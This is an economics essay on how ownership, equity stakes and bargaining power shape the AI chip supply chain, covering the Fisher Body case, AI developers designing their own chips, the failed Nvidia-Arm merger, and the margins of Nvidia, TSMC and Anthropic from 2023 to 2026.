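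Firms that own a supplier do not necessarily use what it makes. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) found that roughly half of the upstream plants in American goods-producing industries sent nothing to their own firm's downstream plants. The paper's slides include a robustness check on about 34,000 observations of plants that reported relatively many shipments. The median plant in that check sent 0.2% of its shipments to other plants in its firm, and three quarters sent less than 7%. Atalay and colleagues suggest that common ownership mainly helps firms share intangible inputs, such as managers' knowledge.

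Ownership still affects where goods go. According to *How Wide is the Firm Border?*, one more plant owned by the shipping firm in a postal district increases shipments there as much as a 40% reduction in distance. But the study of input flows suggests a different reason for a developer to have its own chip team. The developer's model designers can tell that team years ahead what the next models will need. They might not want to tell Nvidia, which also supplies every other developer.

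### The dispute over Fisher Body

Economists have long used General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body as the standard example of a company buying a supplier to escape hold-up. In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. The exclusive contract protected Fisher's investment in equipment for GM's cars. According to Klein, Crawford and Alchian, it also left GM exposed when demand for closed cars unexpectedly soared. Fisher earned its 17.6% on labour and transport, so it had reason to use too many workers and keep its plants far from GM's. On this account, GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926 because it could no longer tolerate the arrangement.

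Ronald Coase rejected this story in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919. Coase found that Fisher had built its new plants close to GM's, and he saw no evidence that it had used wasteful methods or held up GM. In the same year, Robert Freeland argued that GM wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, who ran the company, and that the merger gave the brothers more power over GM. GM's ownership of the factories did not prevent the brothers from threatening to leave.

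Klein defended the hold-up explanation but eventually narrowed it mainly to one episode, Fisher's reluctance to pay for a new body plant beside GM's Buick factory in Flint. Coase's evidence seems to rule out the original claims of badly placed plants and deliberate waste, but a dispute over who should pay for the Flint plant remains plausible. Either way, GM's 60% stake did not give it full control of Fisher for the first five years, because a voting trust limited its power until 1924.

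### Developers that design their own chips

AI developers have mostly chosen to design chips themselves instead of buying a chip designer. Google did so first, and it uses its TPUs to train its own models and rents them to other developers. In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom presented Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running finished models for users). Anthropic confirmed in August that it was assembling a chip team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026).

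| Developer | Chip | Dependence it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, in use | Nvidia | Broadcom, TSMC, memory makers, ASML |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, presented in June 2026 | Nvidia, for inference | Broadcom, a foundry, memory makers, ASML, data-centre owners |
| Anthropic | Planned | Nvidia and the cloud companies' own chips | A foundry (reportedly Samsung), memory makers, ASML, data-centre owners |

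A developer's own chips replace the chip designer, the supplier for which it already has the most alternatives. In the example with four suppliers, a developer that pays for its own chip keeps only a quarter of the designer's former share, and the foundry, the memory maker and the owner of the data centre take the rest.

AI may weaken the designers' position further by making chips easier to design. OpenAI and Broadcom designed Jalapeño in only nine months because AI did some of the work that engineers used to do by hand. Anthropic plans to train Claude to test chip designs, including by a method that checks a design under every combination of operating conditions. A new chip factory still takes years to build, so foundries may gain much of the bargaining power that designers lose.

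Samsung would give Anthropic its first substantial alternative to TSMC, and it also makes high-bandwidth memory, so Anthropic might get two scarce inputs from one company. But Samsung, like TSMC, needs ASML's machines. And if Anthropic adapts the chip closely to Samsung's manufacturing process, moving the design to TSMC would take a long time, so Anthropic would have replaced one supplier-specific investment with another.

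How many purchased chips a custom chip can replace also depends on the work it does. SiliconANGLE expects Anthropic's chip to specialise in inference, like Jalapeño. Anthropic uses most of its compute for research, which also involves inference, so the chip might do some of that work too. But Anthropic would probably still buy other companies' chips for training.

Anthropic wants to design the chip together with its future models. This fits the property-rights theory well, because each would be worth much less without the other, so one firm should control both. OpenAI shares the work with Broadcom, so it matters who owns the design. If Broadcom owns essential parts of it, OpenAI can't simply take the chip to another partner, and Broadcom can ask for more when they negotiate the next version.

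### Could chip manufacturers take over AI?

A supplier could also move into the developers' business. Suppose a learning algorithm that hardly anyone can improve on is discovered and leaks. The developers' knowledge would then be worth little, and whoever had the most chips could run the most AI. A foundry gets chips at the cost of making them. It also has the blueprints of its customers' chips, while its customers don't know how to run its factories. It could stop selling chips, put them into its own data centres and make everyone else rent access to them.

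The first step of this argument currently fails. Developers still overtake one another every few weeks by improving their models, and a foundry that copied last year's methods would fall behind. Buying a developer wouldn't necessarily help, because its researchers could leave, much as GM feared the Fisher brothers would. Even if an algorithm leaked, several foundries could use it and would compete with one another. TSMC has built its business on a promise not to compete with its customers. If it broke that promise or used their blueprints, those customers would have a strong reason to pay for better factories at Samsung and Intel.

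A foundry with enough bargaining power may not need to own an AI developer, since it can charge for its share of the surplus. Ownership becomes more useful when a supplier can't charge the leader more than other buyers. Suppose a cluster costs 50 to supply and is worth 105 to the leader and 80 to a laggard. If the laggard could resell its cluster to the leader, the supplier has to charge both the same price. Its most profitable choice is to sell each of them a cluster at 80, for a total profit of 60. At that price the laggard earns nothing, so the supplier can buy it cheaply. The supplier then uses one cluster itself, gaining 30, and sells the other to the leader for up to 105. Its profit rises to as much as 85, and the leader loses up to the full 25 it used to keep. Lafontaine and Slade describe this motive for mergers in general terms.

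Some suppliers, such as SpaceX, already compete with the AI developers they supply. Nvidia offers its own models and a platform for adapting them, as Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024. It has a reason to do this besides replacing its customers, since cheap models that run on its chips make the chips more attractive. Google is the most integrated company, but like other chip designers it relies on TSMC for manufacturing.

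### Owning part of a partner

Suppliers and developers buy shares in each other more often than they merge. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A month later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Amazon and Google also own parts of Anthropic.

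Such a stake can lower the supplier's price, because a supplier that charges more loses a little as a shareholder, but it doesn't necessarily leave the developer's other shareholders better off. Suppose the supplier owns 12% of the developer, the most that Amazon's agreement with Anthropic normally allows, and the two firms bargain over a surplus of 100 with equal patience and no fallbacks. Without the stake, the supplier's price gives it 50 above cost. With the stake, Nash's solution sets the price at 43.2 above cost, and the developer's profit rises to 56.8. The supplier receives 6.8 of that profit as a shareholder, so it still ends up with 50, and the other shareholders also still have 50. A 27% stake would reduce the price to 31.5 above cost and leave these totals unchanged.

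The stake matters if the supplier posts a price and the developer decides how much to buy. In the double-markup example, a supplier that owns 12% of the developer would charge about 47 instead of 50, and one that owns 27% would charge about 42. Customers would pay a little less and buy a little more, so small stakes remove only a small part of the double markup.

A supplier that owned part of a rival developer but not of the leader would have another reason to charge the leader more, since some of the leader's lost customers would go to the rival. Nvidia and Microsoft have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they gain less from favouring either one. But they also have less to gain from a price war between the two, which could matter if they ever had a say in the developers' prices.

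A share of a company's profit is different from control of its assets. Hart and Moore note that a firm can acquire part of another's profits by contract, and needs to integrate only if it wants control. Microsoft's power over OpenAI, for example, came from its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud services. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI, because Microsoft was developing competing models. OpenAI later negotiated an end to the exclusivity and signed with Oracle and others, although Microsoft remained a large shareholder.

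Customers have also invested in suppliers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of ASML for about €3.85 billion and to contribute another €1.38 billion to its research. Intel took 15%, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%. ASML was trying to develop lithography with extreme ultraviolet light, which required an enormous investment whose benefits would go largely to chip manufacturers. Aguirre judges that the partnership was essential to the technology. The shares normally carried no votes, and ASML remained free to sell to everyone, so the deal dealt with underinvestment without giving any investor the power to cut off the others' supply. It did not limit what ASML could charge later, though the investors would get some of that money back while they held the shares. TSMC sold its shares in 2015, before it used the technology in mass production.

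AMD's agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 worked more like a discount. OpenAI planned to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI gets the shares in instalments as it installs chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The last target is $600, at which all the shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD's other shareholders pay for this through dilution, but they also gain if the deal turns AMD into a serious competitor of Nvidia. The warrants reward OpenAI for building up a second source of chips, which should also improve its terms with Nvidia.

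### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

The law limits a company's ability to buy an essential supplier. Arm designs processor technology and licenses it to many chip companies, including Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021, arguing mainly that Nvidia could cut its competitors off from Arm's designs, which is known as foreclosure. The companies abandoned the deal two months later. Aguirre describes the deal as the first major vertical merger in the AI supply chain to end after litigation.

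Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's technology to everyone. Grossman and Hart's theory helps explain why such a promise may not reassure Nvidia's competitors. A contract can guarantee a licence at a certain price, but it can hardly specify whose needs Arm's engineers should put first when planning the next design, or how quickly they should answer a competitor's questions. Nvidia would have decided these matters as Arm's owner.

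A developer or chip designer that tried to buy TSMC or ASML would face a stronger form of the same objection, because its competitors would have no other supplier. The governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands would presumably object too. A developer can still design its own chips, or buy a small supplier before it becomes essential. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to examine not only mergers but also investments and exclusive contracts, which can also give a large technology company power over a developer.

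## What suppliers charged from 2023 to 2026

Nvidia and TSMC have charged less than one might expect from bargaining theory. In 2026, demand for their products exceeded what they could make, but the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that both were charging well below what buyers would pay. Memory makers, who compete with one another, raised their prices several-fold.

### Prices and margins along the chain

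Nvidia's annual accounts show that its gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, rose from 56.9% in the year to January 2023 to 72.7% the next year and 75.0% the year after. Direct cost includes manufacturing and memory but not research. The first figure was unusually low because Nvidia had written off unsold chips, but the margin was only 64.9% even a year earlier, so the first rush for AI chips did raise Nvidia's markup.

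The boom of 2026 has hardly changed Nvidia's gross margin. The company reported a margin of 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025 and 74.8% for the same quarter of 2026, while its revenue doubled from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion. Most of the extra profit came from selling more systems, and more expensive ones, at about the same percentage markup.

Nvidia expects memory costs to reduce its gross margin. In August 2026 it forecast a margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter to January 2027, and a recovery to 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year once its own price increases took effect, according to TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described this as ripping the Band-Aid off, according to Moriarty's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (2026). In November the company repeated its margin forecast for the January quarter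 and said it expected revenue of $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that revenue, a drop of about three percentage points would reduce the quarter's gross profit by about $4 billion.

SemiAnalysis estimated that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026 (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026, *AI Value Capture*). The estimate covers memory in general, and the price of high-bandwidth memory, which makers often sell under long contracts, may have moved differently. Phones, personal computers and servers compete for much of the same production, so prices could rise this much without makers bargaining hard with any AI developer. Competition among makers gives buyers little protection when all of them are sold out, as the earlier calculation for three memory makers showed. But prices driven up by scarcity can fall just as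 quickly, and the same companies lost a great deal of money in the slump of 2023.

TSMC's annual accounts show gross margins of about 54% in 2023, 56% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues described TSMC's prices as relatively stable, although they expected its most sought-after production lines to run above normal capacity in the second half of the year. They called its failure to charge more a strategic error. *TSMC does not rule out price rises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the company's finance chief, Wendell Huang, ruled out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" increases, while its chairman told shareholders he would "like" to raise prices.

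TSMC reportedly plans to charge 5% to 10% more for advanced chips in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reported in July that customers would pay a further premium of 10% to 15% for high-performance chips beyond the volume they originally ordered. If both increases are at the top of their ranges and a third of a customer's order is extra, the customer's average price rises by about 15%. The premium falls most heavily on customers whose demand has grown unexpectedly, which may include the chip designers supplying a developer that has just taken the lead.

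By November, several foundries were notifying Taiwanese chip designers of wafer price increases of 10% to more than 20%, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). TrendForce expects the steepest increases for older, smaller wafers that leading AI chips don't use. TSMC has also reportedly begun to set a credit limit for each customer and to demand cash for any part of an order above it. When it allocates capacity, it considers each customer's progress in building data centres.

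Even the largest of these increases would be modest for Nvidia. Its direct costs are about 25% of its revenue, so a 10% increase in TSMC's prices would take at most about 2.5% of its revenue. The actual share would be smaller because Nvidia also pays memory makers and others.

Cloud companies have also raised their prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rent for an H100, an Nvidia GPU introduced in 2022, rose 40% on one-year contracts between October 2025 and May 2026. The chip had not improved, and its owners had already paid for it, so most of the increase was extra profit for the cloud companies. Nvidia got none of it directly.

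### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic's filings show what developers have left after paying for compute. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Some entries for the first two quarters are differences between published totals.

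| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Under 0.70 |
| First of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| Second of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Third of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 32 cents for every extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by about 80 cents between the second and third. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48%. The main reason was Anthropic's expensive short-term capacity. Dina cites TechCrunch's judgment that the weaker margin is probably temporary.

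Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributed this to computing costs, but the loss also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

SemiAnalysis estimated in May that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models for customers had risen from 38% to over 70% since the start of the year. The compute figures in the table include research, as Sacra notes, so they don't show this margin directly. But Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of its compute to serve customers. If the cost splits in the same proportion, serving customers cost less than $3 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. That leaves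 a margin above 80% before other direct costs, so the SemiAnalysis estimate looks plausible and perhaps a little low. SemiAnalysis also estimated annualised revenue at over $44 billion, which fits second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion.

### Why a margin is not a bargaining share

A supplier's gross margin depends on its price and cost, but its share of the surplus also depends on what the product is worth to the buyer. If a cluster costs 50 and sells for 100, the supplier's gross margin is 50%. If the cluster is worth 150 to the developer, the surplus is 100 and the supplier gets half of it. With the same margin, the supplier would get an eighth of the surplus if the cluster were worth 450, and five sixths if it were worth 110.

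Margins can also change for reasons unrelated to bargaining. A chip factory has large fixed costs, which it spreads over more chips when it is busy. If those costs are 40 and each chip sells for 1, selling 100 chips instead of 80 raises the margin from 50% to 60% at the same price. This probably explains some of the increase in TSMC's margin since 2023.

Nvidia's expected decline shows the opposite problem. Suppose one of its systems sells for 100 and costs 25 to make, and more expensive memory then raises the cost to 29.

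| Nvidia's response | Price | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| Absorbs the extra cost | 100 | 29 | 71 | 71% |
| Adds the extra cost to the price | 104 | 29 | 75 | 72% |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | 116 | 29 | 87 | 75% |

Nvidia's margin falls by three points even if customers pay the whole cost of the memory. Nvidia forecasts a margin of 71% to 72% and then 72% to 73%, about what one would expect if it absorbed most of the increase in memory costs at first and later passed it on dollar for dollar. In that case, its customers would eventually pay the memory makers' higher prices, and Nvidia would earn as much per system as before.

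A high margin may also compensate Nvidia for risk. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. At the October quarter's rate, $390 billion is more than three years of direct costs. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. If demand collapsed, Nvidia would still owe much of this money.

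Measuring Nvidia's share properly requires knowing what its chips are worth to customers. Nishball and colleagues estimate this for Vera Rubin, the system that Nvidia began shipping in 2026. A specialised cloud company must charge about $4.92 per GPU-hour to earn its usual return of 15.6% a year. In theory, a customer would pay up to $12.25, the rent at which the same computation would cost as much as on Nvidia's previous system. At $4.92, the customer keeps the difference of $7.33. The estimate implies that Nvidia could charge about 40% more for its servers and still make computation cheaper than before.

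The $12.25 ceiling depends on the old system's rent, since a customer that rejects the new system can rent the old one. That rent will probably fall once the new system is widely available, which would lower the ceiling. The $4.92 floor already includes Nvidia's usual profit on the server. The $7.33 difference therefore measures the gain from one generation of chips to the next, and is little help in determining how Nvidia and its customers divide the rest.

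Comparing what different buyers pay for the same product avoids some of these problems. According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia charges all kinds of customers similar prices for GPUs, but it charges smaller cloud companies up to twice as much as the largest ones for some network equipment. This adds only about 10% to the total cost of a typical cluster. The largest companies pay less because they can design their own networks, as bargaining theory would predict. Nothing in these estimates suggests that a cloud company pays Nvidia more because its tenant is the leading developer, so by this test Nvidia has not used its bargaining power over the leader.

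### The dispute over who captures the value

In May 2026, two analyses of this market reached nearly opposite conclusions. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the value to go to hardware firms and the businesses that use AI, rather than to the developers. They argue that a customer can switch developers by changing a setting, but nobody can quickly replace TSMC. Developers also have to spend their profits on the next model to stay ahead. EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, also put its earnings into keeping its lead, and it needed rescuing by 1980.

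SemiAnalysis agrees that hardware firms captured the value from 2023 to 2025, but thinks this changed when AI agents began to work well in December 2025. Customers now get far more from each unit of text a model produces, and better chips and software have made that text much cheaper to produce. SemiAnalysis thinks developers keep most of the new value because cheaper models are still noticeably worse and no developer has enough chips to serve the whole market.

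In absolute terms, hardware firms still earn far more than AI developers. Nvidia's operating profit in the quarter to October was $77.5 billion, over four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. SemiAnalysis can therefore be right only about the value added since late 2025. Nvidia's profit also comes largely from companies building capacity for future years, which AI customers have not yet paid for. If the expected demand doesn't appear, those companies' investors will bear the cost.

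The two sides agree that Nvidia and TSMC charge less than the market would bear. This fits poorly with Garicano and Saa-Requejo's claim that the profits flow to the chip suppliers, though they also write that the true scarcity value of compute is "dramatically higher than the contracted price." A supplier that sells below the scarcity price gives the difference to whoever gets the chips. Some of it goes to cloud companies and some to any developer with a cheap long-term contract.

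Third-quarter results partly supported Garicano and Saa-Requejo's warning that Anthropic's first operating profit might not last, as suppliers of short-term compute took a larger share of the company's revenue. Anthropic also estimated that its own price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third, according to Sacra. That is small compared with a revenue increase of $5.4 billion, but it suggests that competition limits what even a leading developer can charge.

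Anthropic may earn a lot because its models are better or because its competitors lack the chips to take its customers, so developers' current margins can't settle the dispute. A better test will come when chips are plentiful. If the leader's price then falls close to the cost of running its models, customers were mostly paying for scarce chips, but if it stays far above that cost, they are paying for the quality of the model.

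Another test would be whether suppliers raise their prices more at renewal when the developer has become more profitable, since a contract signed in 2025 reflects what the parties expected then. It would also help to know what a model earns over its lifetime after training costs. A developer could have a gross margin of 80% on serving customers and still spend all of that profit on the next model, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect.

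The share of the value that goes to users is harder to measure. SemiAnalysis itself spends about 30% as much on AI as on its employees' pay, and says it would pay six times the announced price of Claude Mythos for a faster version, so at least one customer keeps much of the value. But if its competitors adopt the same tools, they may all have to pass most of the savings on to their own customers.

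In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur think both sides pay too much attention to a temporary shortage. They surveyed six older industries that required huge investments, including railways, telecoms and aviation, and found that the firms that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value. Chip manufacturing was an exception because TSMC had a near-monopoly, and cloud computing was another because customers found it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it. Developers could still profit by selling products that customers build their work around, such as AI agents that learn how a company operates.

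This would change what suppliers can bargain over. If customers can't easily leave a developer, its surplus would last longer and be less threatened by new rivals. But selling such products can drive customers away. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

### Why a supplier might charge less than it could

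Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Nvidia and TSMC hold prices down to make the market grow and collect more revenue later. But a lower price can't increase the number of chips a fully booked factory makes; it only affects who gets them and who keeps the profit. Growth could still be the motive if customers spend what they save on larger orders next year, or if rationing keeps small customers in business when an auction would shut them out.

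Nvidia has reason to want those smaller customers because they are less able to design their own chips. Its data-centre revenue from customers other than the largest cloud companies nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion, and grew from about 31% to 44% of the total. This fits a strategy of building up other buyers, but those buyers may just have had more money to spend.

A more convincing explanation is that high prices would encourage customers to pay for a second source. Suppose a foundry earns 10 a year at a moderate price and 14 at a high one, but the high price leads its customers to finance a competitor. Once the competitor opens, the foundry earns 4 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the moderate price is worth 100 in total, while the high price is worth 65 if the competitor takes three years to open and 101 if it takes ten. Patience gives a supplier a reason to charge less here,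 although it lets a supplier demand more in the alternating-offers model.

This explanation also accounts for the contrast with memory. A memory maker that held its price down would bear the whole cost, while its two competitors would share the benefit of keeping a new maker out. Its customers also already have other sources. TSMC's increases, by contrast, might help Intel, which could raise its own prices and still compete (Li, 2026, *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*). But moderate prices have not stopped customers from looking for alternatives. Anthropic is reportedly planning a chip with Samsung, and OpenAI has warrants that give it a stake in AMD's success.

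TSMC also has reason to avoid becoming dependent on Nvidia. Huang said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more, and Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia would gladly pay higher prices if they shut out chip designers with less money. TSMC would earn more at first, but it might later have to bargain with one dominant customer.

Long relationships may also help explain TSMC's restraint in 2026. TSMC tries to protect its profits in slumps, and customers are more likely to accept firm prices in a bad year if it did not exploit them in a good one. Both sides are then protected from large price swings. If customers insist on large discounts as soon as TSMC next has idle capacity, its restraint will have earned little loyalty.

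The cash demands suggest that TSMC is less worried about offending financially weaker customers. For a customer with a 30% discount rate, paying 100 a year early costs as much as paying 130 on time, but a foundry with a 10% rate values that early payment like 110 on time. Because prepaying costs such a customer more than the foundry gains, it makes more sense as protection against customers who might cancel or go bankrupt. A cash-rich firm such as Google can prepay far more easily than a young company, so the demands may determine who gets chips without changing the listed price.

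Finally, suppliers may have been slow to react. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia set its prices on the old assumption that customers would pay less for a unit of computation each year. TSMC has since responded with its terms for 2027, and Nvidia with a revised pricing strategy for its next fiscal year. But Nvidia forecasts a margin of 72% to 73%, which suggests that it mainly wants to recover its higher costs. If delay were the whole explanation, it should now expect a margin above 75%. Slow adjustment probably explains some of the low prices of early 2026, but fear of a second source seems to better explain why the planned increases are still small.

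### What the law and governments allow

Competition law puts fewer direct limits on high prices than on mergers. In the United States, a firm that gained its monopoly lawfully may generally charge what it likes, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2004 in *Verizon v. Trinko*. European Union law forbids a dominant firm from charging unfair prices, but authorities seldom bring such cases, partly because a fair price is hard to determine.

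A supplier that charges a leading developer more than a laggard could also violate the US Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which can prohibit a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods if this harms competition. The act allows price differences that reflect costs or match a competing seller's offer. It covers goods but not services, so it could apply when Nvidia sells chips but generally not when a cloud company rents them out. It therefore gives little protection to a developer that rents most of its compute.

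High prices can still lead authorities to examine a firm's other conduct, such as whether it favours customers who buy all their equipment from it. Nishball and colleagues suggest that fear of this scrutiny helps restrain Nvidia's GPU prices, and that Nvidia has more freedom to charge for memory, where authorities have less reason to worry about its power. The higher network prices for small cloud companies fit this account, but the same pattern could arise because customers have fewer alternatives for some products than for others. Any restraint on GPU prices also hasn't hidden Nvidia's success from regulators, since its gross margin is 75%.

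There is little direct evidence that governments have pressed TSMC or Nvidia to keep prices down. Governments have more clearly affected who can buy from them. In its forecast for the January quarter, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. When export controls exclude Chinese buyers, Nvidia's other customers face less competition for its chips, which should weaken Nvidia's bargaining position at least slightly.

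Governments can also pay for a second source. The United States took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, and a sharp increase in TSMC's prices would strengthen the case for more support. If AI became as necessary as electricity, governments might also regulate prices. Narayanan and Kapur cite their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar's view that regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecom companies couldn't keep more of the value they created. A supplier that expects such intervention has a reason to keep its prices moderate, although it might instead earn as much as possible while it still can.
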